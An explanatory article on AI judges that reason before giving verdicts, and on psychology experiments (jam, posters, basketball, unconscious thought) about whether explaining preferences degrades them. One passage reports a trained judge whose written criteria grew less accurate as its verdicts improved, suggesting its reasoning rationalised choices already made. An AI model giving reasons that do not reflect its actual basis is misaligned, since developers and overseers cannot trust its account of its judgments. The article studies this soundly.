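# Can more deliberation make AI evaluators worse at judging human preferences?

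## What is an AI evaluator, and how can it deliberate?

An AI evaluator, or AI judge, is a language model that scores an answer or picks the best of several, in place of a human rater. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Companies that build language models constantly need judgments about which outputs people would prefer, and since about 2023 they have increasingly used other language models to make those judgments. Many AI judges now write out long reasoning before giving a verdict.

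AI evaluators are needed because much of what people ask of a language model has no answer key. A computer can check a sum or run code against tests, but it cannot look up which of two condolence letters is kinder. Developers therefore ask people, who are slow and expensive. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a pair of answers labelled with a human's choice at about $1.30, compared with one to two cents for a pair that one model writes and another labels. The gap is similar for the more laborious job of marking particular passages in a text. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) gives about $500 for crowdworkers to annotate 1,000 texts and $3.60 for a language model.

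An AI judge's low cost is of little use if its verdicts are unrelated to human ones. To check this, Banerjee and colleagues had two of them and an AI judge label the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. On general helpfulness, the two humans agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, the humans agreed only 60% of the time, less often than the judge agreed with either of them (78% and 66%). The sample is too small to settle much, but the summary figures suggest a basic difficulty in using AI to judge human preferences, since people often disagree about which of two answers is better.

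Developers use the verdicts to compare models and to train them. In a comparison, a judge typically reads many of a new model's answers, each next to a reference answer, and the developer reports the win rate, which is the share of these contests that the new model wins. Votes can also be used to rank models on a leaderboard. *DSArena* (2026) built one ranking from people's votes on 500 pairs of data analyses and further rankings from the votes of three AI judges on the same pairs, to see how closely the rankings matched. Training usually relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A developer can also leave the model unchanged, generate several answers and keep the one with the top score, which is called best-of-N sampling. A judge's errors on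 a leaderboard mislead its readers, but in RLHF they affect the product itself, because training pushes the model towards whatever the judge favours.

### Scores, instant verdicts and written reasoning

The oldest of the three common designs is a reward model that outputs a single number. A reward model is a model that learns from human choices to score answers, usually so that another model can train on the scores. To make one, as *RewardBench* (2024) describes, developers copy a language model and train the copy on labelled preferences. They first remove the part that predicts the next word and put in its place a simple calculation that turns the network's final internal state into one number. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one "chosen" and one "rejected". The scores acquire their meaning from the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and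 Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Two examples:

Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 differ by 1.0, so P = sigmoid(1.0) ≈ 0.73. Scores of 4.8 and 4.7 differ by 0.1, so P = sigmoid(0.1) ≈ 0.52.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that only the gap between two answers' scores matters, so adding ten to every score would change no prediction. Training minimises log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. Each pair's influence on the model is proportional to 1 − sigmoid(d), so a pair with a gap of 0.1 has about ten times as much influence as a pair with a gap of 3, and a pair in the wrong order has more still. Training is therefore driven mostly by the pairs that the model scores closely or gets wrong. A small gap gives a probability near one half, which shows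 that a choice is close but not why. For example, a probability of 0.73 fits a population in which 73% of people firmly prefer A as well as one in which everyone wavers and chooses A 73% of the time.

The next design keeps the language model whole and asks it for the winner. The developer writes a prompt containing the question, the two answers and an instruction to reply with "A" or "B". The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, as usual, and the letter with the higher probability is the verdict. Some judges give a grade instead. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had judges grade answers from 0 to 9 and, when using the grades for training, averaged the possible grades weighted by their probabilities. A judge that puts 50% on a grade of 6, 30% on 7 and 20% on 8 awards 6.7, which preserves some of its uncertainty.

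A direct judge gives its verdict without writing any reasoning. It may name the winner at once, or it may be a reward model that outputs only a number. A large network still does a lot of calculation on each word it reads, but the amount between the last word of the prompt and the verdict is fixed, however hard the case.

A reasoning judge gets around that limit by writing out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its verdict. It reads what it has already written as it produces each new word, so it can build on intermediate results. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a request to sort 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 in descending order. One response gives only the correct answer, while the other gives the wrong order in a full sentence. In this illustration, a scoring model gives the two responses nearly equal scores, 4.8 and 4.7. An ordinary language-model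 judge praises the wrong response's formatting and picks it. The reasoning judge notes that 9.9 is larger than 9.11 and picks the correct response.

Real chains of thought are longer than that. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges whose reasoning settled at around 500 tokens (word fragments) when comparing two answers. The judges tended to set out criteria, draft their own reference answer, and then recheck whether each response was correct. Drafting a reference answer is very useful for judging answers to a maths problem, but less obviously useful for judging a love poem.

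Reasoning judges have moved from research papers into the training of major models. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its flagship models, the Chinese developer DeepSeek explains that for hard-to-verify tasks it stopped using reward models that output only a number, because those models require extensive human annotation. Instead, the same network that writes the answers also reasons about them and judges them, which requires only a small set of human annotations. Such a judge relies less on recorded human choices and more on its own reasoning about what makes an answer good.

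### How developers make a reasoning judge

The simplest way to make an AI evaluator deliberate is to ask an existing model to reason before it judges. Many current models have a thinking mode that a developer can switch on or off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared the two modes in small Qwen3 models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, with the same prompt content in both. Such models have not been trained specifically to judge. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that their reasoning habits come mostly from training on problems with verifiable answers. Whether those habits carry over to judging is an open question in each new domain.

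Developers can instead train a judge to imitate rationales written by a larger model, so that it learns that model's way of arguing as well as its judgments. Huang and colleagues started from 10,000 preference pairs, kept those that their judge models got wrong at least once in three tries, and removed near-duplicates and pairs with doubtful labels, which left 707. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, wrote a rationale for each pair, and the smaller judge learned to reproduce them. Liu and colleagues trained their judges to imitate both the thinking and the grades of a larger model.

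The remaining method is reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. The judge writes several chains of thought for the same pair of answers. Each chain gets a reward of 1 if it ends in the right verdict and 0 otherwise, and training makes the kind of reasoning that leads to right verdicts more likely. Whitehouse and colleagues used this rule, and in one variant rewarded the judge only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders, since many judges favour whichever answer comes first. Developers often train the judge by imitation before using reinforcement learning.

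Studies that train judges to reach "correct" verdicts differ in what they count as correct. Whitehouse and colleagues used no human choices. For everyday requests, they made the worse answer by having a model reply to a distorted version of the request, so they knew the right verdict from how they had built the pair. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used verdicts from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Huang and colleagues used collections of human preferences. All three studies produced judges that reason, but only Huang and colleagues rewarded reasoning for arriving at what people had chosen.

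Rewarding a judge only for its verdict also leaves its reasoning unsupervised. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a judge to list criteria, name a winner on each and then name an overall winner. Reinforcement learning on the overall verdict raised its accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, while accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Accuracy on the criteria was measured against evaluations that a model had extracted from human feedback. Its fall as the verdicts improved suggests that part of the judge's reasoning justified a choice it would have made anyway.

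Researchers reporting results on reasoning judges therefore need to explain how they made the judges. In Huang and colleagues' tests, one 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost ten points of accuracy when prompted to reason. After training as a reasoning judge, it scored at least twelve points higher than it had when giving direct verdicts before training. If the experiment had tested only prompting, it would have found that reasoning made this model less accurate.

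### Marking the judge

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, which are people's recorded choices or ratings. The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer marked as better by the human label. A reward model's pick is the answer it scores higher. Random guessing gives 50% on pairs and less on tests with more options. In most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the judge must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%.

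The upper limit on a judge's accuracy is harder to state than the lower limit because it depends on how much people agree. If 70% of people prefer answer A and each label records the choice of one person picked at random, a judge that always picks A will score about 70% on such pairs. No judge can do better without knowing who labelled them. Modest accuracy may therefore result from poor judgment or from disagreement among people.

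Labels also differ in what they record. Those from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of anonymous models, record what people liked. In the maths portion of Malik and colleagues' benchmark, the preferred answer is the mathematically correct one, which they verified by hand. Papers tend to report agreement with either kind of label as "accuracy", and often average the two into one figure. That average could rise even if a judge became worse at predicting people's votes, provided it improved enough on the maths.

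### What "more deliberation" can mean

The simplest comparison is between judging with reasoning and judging without it. Zhang and colleagues ran the same model on the same pairs with its thinking mode on and then off, and measured the difference in accuracy. Because the model's size and training are the same in both runs, the difference comes from the mode. When a reasoning judge and a direct judge come from different companies, differences in size or training could also affect the result.

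Whether a judge that already reasons should reason for longer is a separate question. Developers control this through reasoning effort, which is how much reasoning a model is allowed or told to do. Effort is often a setting sent with each request. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for example, used judges set to medium or high effort. DeepSeek's latest models have one mode without thinking and two with it, and DeepSeek trained each mode under its own length penalty. The top mode adds a written instruction to consider every alternative and leave no assumption unchecked. A model may not follow its effort setting, however. Liu and colleagues found that their smallest Qwen3 model often skipped thinking even with the mode switched on, so a careful experiment measures the text the judge produced as well as recording the setting.

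An evaluator can also deliberate by making several independent judgments and combining them. Banerjee and colleagues took 32 verdicts on every pair, shuffling the order of the answers, and let the majority decide. A direct judge can do this too, without any written reasoning. Voting works because language models choose their words partly at random, so repeated verdicts can differ. *OSReward* (2026), a study of judges that check whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, ran the same judge twice on the same input and found that 6–9% of verdicts changed.

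Voting reduces that kind of noise but not bias. Suppose a judge compares the same pair of answers several times and picks the one people prefer in 60% of its attempts. The majority of three independent attempts will pick that answer about 65% of the time. If the judge picks it in only 40% of attempts, the majority of three will pick it about 35% of the time, and more votes will lower that figure further. A longer chain of thought is different in principle, because it may introduce a consideration that the judge had missed, or one that it should have ignored.

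The case for written reasoning is fairly strong when someone can check the answer. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains in maths and coding, where a judge can go through a solution line by line and find the error. Preferences can't be checked this way, so it is less clear whether reasoning helps a judge predict which story readers enjoyed or which picture they found beautiful. Many of those people chose quickly and could not have said why. Reasoning might still help, for instance by helping the judge notice that a story ignored the request, but it might also draw the judge towards whatever is easy to put into words. Psychologists have long had grounds to suspect a similar effect in people, most famously from an experiment with strawberry jam.

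## What did psychologists find when people explained their preferences?

Wilson and Schooler (1991) reported the jam experiment in *Thinking too much*, alongside a larger one on choosing college courses. In both, some students had to work out why they felt as they did before giving their opinion. Psychologists call this procedure reasons analysis, whether people write their reasons down or only think about them.

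To show that analyzing reasons makes people's preferences worse, researchers need a standard to compare those preferences with. Wilson and Schooler used expert opinion. Later experiments used people's satisfaction some weeks afterwards and the results of basketball games.

### Agreement with experts

*Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products, had seven trained tasters rate 45 strawberry jams on 16 characteristics, such as sweetness and aroma, and ranked the jams by their average ratings. Wilson and Schooler bought the jams ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th, so the five varied widely in quality.

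*Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, describes the procedure for laboratories that want to repeat the experiment. Each of the 49 students came alone, after three hours without food, and tasted the five jams from plastic spoons. Written instructions told students in the reasons group to analyse why they felt as they did about each jam. After tasting, they listed their reasons for liking or disliking each one. The experimenter told them the list was only for organising their thoughts, then threw it away. Students in the control group tasted the same jams and then wrote about why they had chosen their major. A second experimenter, who did not know which group a student was in, asked everyone to rate each jam from 1 to 9 and post the form through a slot in a covered box.

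Students had little need to choose ratings they could defend to others, because the ratings were anonymous and the lists of reasons were thrown away. The control group also wrote down reasons, but for an unrelated decision, and could think about the jams for as long as they liked. The experiment therefore tested the effect of looking for reasons behind a preference more than the effect of thinking for longer. The reasons group knew while tasting that they would have to explain themselves, which may have changed what they noticed in the jams.

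To measure agreement, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between each student's ratings and the experts' ranking. This is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With five jams and no ties, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 20

A student who swapped the experts' favourite with their third choice would have two rank differences of 2, so the squared differences would sum to 8 and the correlation would be 0.6. Swapping the favourite with the fourth choice would give two differences of 3, a sum of squares of 18 and a correlation of 0.1.

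The two groups' averages were close to these examples. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel put the control group's average near 0.6. Culture Making's *thinking too much about strawberry jam*, a popular retelling, gives 0.11 for the reasons group and adds that these students preferred the experts' least favourite of the five jams to the experts' favourite. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. The control group's average was significantly above zero, while the reasons group's was not. An average near zero could come from students rating at random, or from a mixture of students who agreed with the experts and students who firmly disagreed.

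The experts' ranking came from analysis, so this result doesn't show that instinct is better than analysis. The trained tasters had broken each jam down into 16 characteristics. The students had no such training and had to come up with their own reasons on the spot.

In the course experiment, 243 students considered courses they could take the following semester. Some analysed the reasons for their feelings about the courses, others evaluated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. Student evaluations of the courses served as the expert opinion. Both kinds of deliberation led students to choices that matched it less well than the control group's did.

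Wilson and Schooler concluded that the two kinds of deliberation impaired people's judgment in different ways. Reasons analysis can lead people to choose using poor criteria. Evaluating many attributes can make their judgments more moderate, so they distinguish less between the options. Suppose a student would ordinarily rate three courses 8, 5 and 2. After reasons analysis she might rate them 4, 8 and 3, which is about as decisive but favours a different course. After evaluating every attribute she might rate them 6, 5 and 4. The order is the same, but the gaps are so small that a passing doubt could change her choice. An AI judge that lists criteria and marks each answer on all of them is performing a task more like evaluating attributes than analysing reasons. Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999) later re-examined the course experiment with a modified procedure in *Thinking too much or too little?*.

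Wilson and Schooler claimed only that introspection *can* lower the quality of preferences, and their claim depends on using agreement with experts to measure quality. Wilson acknowledged the problem with this measure in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993). If experts prefer one brand of jam and a shopper prefers another, the shopper loses nothing by buying the one she likes. The students who gave reasons might even have formed better-informed preferences than those who did not.

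### Satisfaction weeks later

Wilson and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which people took home what they chose and lived with it. They showed five posters to 43 women studying at the University of Virginia. Two were of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh. The other three were humorous: a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two photographs of cats with captions. In an earlier test, the paintings had been much more popular.

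The researchers randomly assigned the women to two groups. The 22 in the reasons group explained why they liked or disliked each poster. The 21 in the control group answered questions about their major, their choice of university and their career plans. As in the jam experiment, the experimenter threw the reasons away, and everyone then rated the posters anonymously from 1 to 9.

The experimenter then said that the study was over and that, as a surprise, each student could keep a copy of the poster she liked best. The experimenter left the room while the student chose from bins of posters, which were rolled up so that only their blank backs showed. The researchers later worked out the choices by counting the posters left in each bin.

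| Poster | Average rating, control group | Average rating, reasons group | Share taking it, control group | Share taking it, reasons group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Monet | 7.48 | 6.59 | 62% | 41% |
| Balloon cartoon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0% | 9% |
| Cat, "Gimme a Break" | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0% | 18% |
| Cat, "One Step at a Time" | 3.76 | 4.83 | 5% | 9% |

Students in the control group rated the paintings about 3.2 points higher than the humorous posters on average. In the reasons group the gap was only about 0.6 points, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). In the control group, 20 of the 21 students took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 in the reasons group. At the control group's rate, about one student in the reasons group would have taken a humorous poster, but eight did. Giving reasons therefore seems to have changed the choices of about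 seven of the 22 students, while most chose the kind of poster they would probably have chosen anyway.

The reasons group's average ratings of the two kinds of poster were closer together largely because its students disagreed more with one another about which kind was better. Someone who saw only the averages could easily mistake this disagreement for indifference. To check whether giving reasons had weakened each student's preferences, Wilson and colleagues subtracted her lowest rating from her highest, and found no significant difference between the groups. They add that Wilson and Schooler had also found no narrowing in the reasons group's ratings.

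Students wrote about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster (1.95 on average) as for disliking it (0.92). For each painting, the averages were closer, at 1.59 for liking and 1.20 for disliking. Wilson and colleagues infer that the appeal of the humorous posters was easier to put into words. The attitude implied by a student's reasons also correlated strongly with her later ratings (0.93 on average). People can pick reasons to suit feelings they already have, so this correlation alone does not show that the reasons changed anyone's mind. Stronger evidence is that ratings differed between groups the researchers had assigned at random.

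At the end of the semester, another experimenter telephoned the students and reached 40 of the 43, most of them two to six weeks after the experiment. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. Wilson and colleagues converted the answers to a common scale on which the average student scores zero and the unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. The control group averaged 0.26 and the reasons group −0.26 (p = 0.02).

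The reasons group's satisfaction with their posters seems to have dropped after they chose them. Before choosing, they rated those posters about 8.4 on average, compared with about 7.9 in the control group. The drop is somewhat surprising, because people usually come to like something more once they have chosen it.

Later satisfaction differs from expert agreement because it compares a person's choice with her own feelings. A student who loves her cat poster has chosen well by this standard, even if an art critic would disagree. Later satisfaction also differs from what she prefers at the moment of choosing. The correlation between students' ratings and the posters they took averaged 0.60 and did not differ significantly between students who had analyzed their reasons and those who had not. The difference in satisfaction appeared only in the later telephone calls. Most human labels for AI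 judges record a choice made on the spot, so a judge could predict them well without predicting what people would be glad to have chosen a month later.

Wilson and colleagues propose that giving reasons temporarily changed people's attitudes and that their original feelings then returned. They did not measure those original feelings, and some of their figures do not fully fit this explanation. If the regret came from switching to a humorous poster, students who gave reasons but still took a painting should have been as satisfied as the control students who took one. Their satisfaction averaged −0.10, compared with 0.23 for those control students. Students who gave reasons and took a humorous poster were the least satisfied, at −0.45, but the researchers reached only six of them. The comparison is weak evidence because it involves so few students and they sorted themselves into groups by choosing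 a poster. Giving reasons may have reduced satisfaction even when it did not change the choice.

The effect also seemed to depend on how much the students knew about art. Wilson and colleagues asked 35 of them how many art courses they had taken and split them at the median. Among those who had taken fewer, the average rating for the paintings was 7.39 in the control group and 5.56 in the reasons group. Among those who had taken more, the averages were 6.25 and 6.50. This pattern is suggestive at best, because the difference between the two kinds of student was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

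Wilson and colleagues expected analysing reasons to do harm only when the reasons that come to mind conflict with a person's initial feelings, which is more likely with a painting than with a can opener. They did not recommend that people trust their instincts, and they warned that their participants had introspected only briefly and that longer, deeper analysis might not do the same harm. Repetition did not seem to help, though. In another of their studies, people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once.

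### Predictions with a known result

The psychologists Halberstadt and Levine (1999) tested reasons analysis on predictions of basketball games, which can be checked against the results instead of anyone's taste. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter in a book on predicting college tournaments, describes how they recruited people who considered themselves basketball experts to predict the winners of the eight games in the round of sixteen of the American men's college championship, in 1995 and 1996. One group analysed the games and listed three reasons for each prediction, while the other was told to use gut feeling and avoid drawn-out analysis.

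The fans who relied on gut feeling picked 70.4% of winners, and those who gave reasons picked 65.2%, a statistically significant difference. Over eight games, that is about 5.6 correct predictions compared with 5.2. The difference is small, and part of it may be because the instruction to use gut feeling improved predictions. The control groups in the jam and poster experiments had no instructions about how to think, so those experiments better isolate the effect of giving reasons.

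Another difficulty is that two tournaments provide only sixteen results at this stage, and recruiting more fans does not add any. If giving reasons makes fans more willing to back an underdog, it will seem to harm their predictions in a year when the favourites win and improve them in a year of upsets. Halberstadt and Levine suggested a similar effect, in which reasoning brings particular facts to mind and leads people to neglect a team's overall record.

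The fans thought of themselves as experts, yet they still did worse when they gave reasons. This is harder to reconcile with the poster experiment, where the effect seemed weaker among students who knew more about art. The chapter also describes a study by Kiesler and colleagues (2001), in which the fans who scored highest on a basketball quiz were the worst at picking tournament winners. Knowing a lot about a subject may therefore protect people's tastes from reasons analysis, but not their predictions. Backing the teams that the betting market favoured would have given 78.1% correct, well ahead of both the fans who gave reasons and those who relied on gut feeling.

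The games in the basketball study had definite scores, but no amount of analysis beforehand could have revealed them. An AI judge faces a similar task when it predicts which of two stories a reader will prefer, because the reader's choice is a definite answer that the judge cannot derive from the text alone. The 1999 result implies that giving reasons harms such predictions, but later evidence makes this less certain. *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy of (or Confidence in) Sports Forecasts* (Langbehn, 2023) reports five experiments that found no sign that gut feeling made forecasts more accurate.

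## Have the psychological findings held up?

Popular accounts of this research often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that giving reasons for a preference makes the preference worse. The second is that people choose better among complicated options after a distraction than after careful thought. The third is that describing something, such as a face, in words makes it harder to recognise later. Each claim rests on its own experiments, and some of these have replicated much better than others.

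### Does giving reasons make preferences worse?

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the jam or poster experiment, in which another laboratory repeats the same procedure. Both experiments had fewer than 50 participants, and samples that small can easily exaggerate an effect. Most of the later evidence comes from conceptual replications, which test the same idea with other materials.

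Several studies support the original finding. *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning* (Leisti and Häkkinen, 2017) cites McGlone and colleagues (2005), Yamada (2009) and the poster experiment as evidence that novices who reason about art agree less with experts or regret their choices. In a study of faces by Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone (1996), people who thought about the reasons for their judgments weighted particular features less consistently. For example, they might find a hooked nose attractive on one face and less attractive on a later one.

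Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, tested whether people's overall opinions also waver. Students rated the same objects twice, 40 to 50 minutes apart, mixed in with other objects to make their earlier ratings hard to remember. The researchers told one group that careful thought produces more accurate judgments and asked them to find clear reasons for each rating. They told another group that quick decisions from gut feeling are more accurate. Ratings ran from −25 to 25. The table shows how far a student's rating of an object moved, on average, between the two sessions.

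| Objects | Students | Change after deliberation | Change after gut feeling | Change with no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ideograms | 32 | 7.85 | 5.83 | – |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.82 | 3.09 | – |
| Jelly beans | 60 | 4.72 | 3.19 | 3.44 |

Students who deliberated were less consistent in all three experiments. The jelly bean experiment is the most informative because one group received no instruction about how to think. That group was about as consistent as the gut-feeling group, so deliberation seems to have lowered consistency, rather than gut feeling raising it. In two further experiments, deliberation reduced consistency more when the information was complex.

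The effects are modest, though. The differences for ideograms and paintings only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05 for both), and the largest was about two points on a 50-point scale. The deliberation was also very brief. In the first session, students who deliberated spent under five seconds on each ideogram, compared with 2.4 seconds for those using gut feeling. Consistent judgments also aren't necessarily good ones, since someone could consistently prefer the worse painting. Half of the paintings came from New York's Museum of Modern Art and half from Boston's Museum of Bad Art, and deliberation made no significant difference to how highly students rated either kind.

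Leisti and Häkkinen found that giving reasons eventually helped people compare photographs. Participants chose between pairs of photographs that differed slightly in blur, noise, colour or brightness, explaining their choices in one part of the experiment and choosing silently in another. The researchers counted circular preferences, in which someone picks A over B and B over C, but then C over A. Explaining gave no benefit while the task was completely new, but over a longer run it helped people learn the task and made their preferences more stable.

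The kind of object being judged may explain the conflict. Leisti and Häkkinen point out that the flaws in their photographs were few, easy to overlook and easy to name. The differences between two faces or two paintings are often obvious but hard to put into words. *The Fewer Reasons, the More You Like It!*, another study of image quality, describes experiments in which explaining a choice seemed to draw attention to less important attributes, while people who chose without explaining relied more on the most important one. Paying attention to minor attributes could improve or worsen a judgment, depending on how much those attributes should count.

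The jam experiment also has a weakness, because most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them and so were partly analysing memories. Psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks make this point in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, which draws on their book *Open Minded*. According to a footnote in the original paper, five participants gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and they agreed more closely with the experts. Newell and Shanks accept that five people are too few for a firm conclusion. They also suggest that students may have matched their ratings to their reasons in case the experimenter was checking for consistency, but this is less convincing because the ratings were anonymous.

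### Is distraction better than careful thought?

The claim about distraction became popular after the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues published an experiment on choosing cars in *Science* in 2006. *On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard form of the task. Participants read twelve facts about each of four fictional cars, one fact at a time, such as whether a car's mileage is good or poor. The best car is the one with the most good attributes. One group then thinks about the cars for a few minutes while another does a puzzle, and everyone picks a car. Dijksterhuis's theory is that the puzzle occupies conscious attention while the unconscious mind, which has a much larger capacity, continues to weigh the facts.

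Newell and Shanks (2014) report in *Unconscious influences on decision making* that 60% of the distracted participants in the 2006 experiment chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who thought carefully. Guessing among the four cars would also give 25%. Each group had only about 20 people, so the difference is roughly twelve people against five.

Unlike reasons analysis, this task didn't require anyone to explain a preference, and those who thought carefully had to do so from memory. The researchers also decided which car was best by counting attributes, which made cup holders as important as fuel economy. Newell and colleagues (2009) asked participants in a similar experiment how much each attribute mattered to them. Most had chosen the car that suited their own priorities, whether they had thought carefully, done a puzzle or chosen at once.

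Dijksterhuis and colleagues objected that people can invent priorities after making a choice to justify it. Usher and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem by asking about priorities beforehand, and their result supports the original claim. Almost 70% of distracted participants chose the option that best fitted their priorities, compared with fewer than 30% of those who thought carefully.

Individual experiments disagreed, so researchers turned to meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, Acker (2008) ran a replication with 98 students, then pooled 17 experiments and found little evidence that distraction helps. Only five of the 17 had found a significant advantage for distraction, and these had the largest effects and the smallest samples. This pattern can arise from selective publication. A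 small experiment reaches statistical significance only if it finds a large difference, so if journals prefer significant results, the small experiments they publish will tend to be those that found a large difference by luck.

Strick, Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2011) pooled a larger collection of published and unpublished results. They found an average advantage for distraction of 0.218 (confidence interval 0.130 to 0.307), which is small by the usual conventions in psychology. They argued that the effect was real but needed the right conditions. For example, it was larger when participants saw pictures of the options, and when the distraction was a word-search puzzle instead of anagrams.

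*The unconscious thought advantage* (Nieuwenstein and van Rijn, 2012) combined the recommended conditions in four experiments and found no significant advantage, but the largest experiment had only 48 participants. Nieuwenstein and colleagues therefore repeated that experiment with 399 students. Each student chose a car and an apartment, one after thinking about the options and the other after doing a word-search puzzle.

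After thinking, 58.2% of students chose the best option, compared with 61.9% after the puzzle, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.30). For students' first choices alone, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%. In six earlier experiments by supporters of the theory, the corresponding figures were 31% and 62%. Nieuwenstein and colleagues calculated that their first-choice results were about 7.8 times as likely if distraction has no effect as if it has the kind of effect those six experiments predict. This is strong evidence against a large effect, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

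Nieuwenstein and colleagues also pooled 61 published results, including their own. Twelve showed a significant advantage for distraction, four showed one for careful thought, and 45 showed no significant difference. On average, distraction had an advantage of 0.15 standard deviations. Many small experiments had large effects in favour of distraction, but few had equally large effects in favour of careful thought. The researchers took this imbalance as a sign that some results had gone unpublished. When they added ten hypothetical results to restore the balance, the average advantage fell to 0.018 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.14.

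That correction assumes the results would be symmetrical if researchers had published everything, which may not be true. The experiment with 399 students doesn't rely on this assumption, so it is the stronger evidence. The pooled results also leave out eight experiments on how satisfied people were with a choice one to five weeks later. They therefore reveal little about the regret that Wilson and colleagues found in the poster experiment.

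Nieuwenstein and colleagues' experiment also tested whether thinking for longer does harm. Half of the students had to think for three minutes, while the others could stop when they were ready, which took them 23 seconds on average. Among those who had to keep thinking, 59.4% chose the best option, compared with 56.9% of those who could stop, so the extra time made no detectable difference. Payne and colleagues (2008) had found that people did worse when they had to keep thinking. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suspect that people make up their minds while reading the facts and rarely change them. If so, the task is a poor test of deliberation, because deliberating affects few people's choices.

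Deliberation can help a great deal when people know the subject well. Newell and Shanks describe a study by Mamede and colleagues (2010) in which expert doctors diagnosed complex cases. Their diagnoses were 50% more accurate when they worked through a case with a structured method than when they answered immediately. Novice doctors did worse on complex cases after deliberating than when they answered immediately.

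### Does describing something make it harder to recognise?

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some participants then described the robber, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described the robber were 25% worse at identifying him in a line-up. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

Later studies suggested that the effect might be much smaller. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Registered Replication Report* by repeating the experiment across many laboratories, using a procedure they had agreed in advance. Participants were 4% less likely than the control group to pick out the robber if they described him immediately after the video, and 16% less likely if they described him after a 20-minute delay.

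The effect therefore seems to be real, but its size depends heavily on when people describe the face. FORRT's *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, classes the replication as successful, but that label fits the delayed version much better than the immediate one.

Melcher and Schooler (1996) found a similar effect for taste, but only in regular wine drinkers with no training. Describing a wine made it harder for them to recognise it later, but did not harm recognition in trained experts or people who seldom drank wine. This fits a proposal by Dijkstra and colleagues (2013), which Leisti and Häkkinen discuss, that putting a judgment into words should do most harm to people who have plenty of experience but lack the concepts to describe it. Experts have those concepts, and novices have no well-developed intuition to disrupt.

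Verbal overshadowing is good evidence that putting an experience into words can interfere with a later judgment, but it doesn't directly show that people's preferences get worse. Picking a robber out of a line-up differs from deciding which jam one likes, because the line-up has a right answer and the witness has only a memory of the robber to go on.

### Do the findings depend on an unconscious mind?

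In their review, Newell and Shanks challenge the broader idea that unconscious processes have a large influence on people's decisions. They argue that researchers have tested people's awareness poorly, overlooked simpler explanations, and too readily accepted conclusions that match their intuitions.

In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), people chose among four identical products, such as pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the one on the far right, but they explained the choice by its quality and denied that its position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't know what influences them. Newell and Shanks offer another explanation. Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and prefers each pair that seems no worse than the one before. She will end up with the last pair, and she will be right to say she chose by quality.

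They also set a stricter test for unconscious thought, in which distraction must lead to better choices than both immediate decisions and careful thought. If distraction beats only careful thought, the distracted group may look good only because the conditions made careful thought unusually difficult. Few experiments have met both requirements. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious* (Calvillo and Penaloza, 2009), for example, found no benefit from distraction, and people who chose immediately consistently did better than chance.

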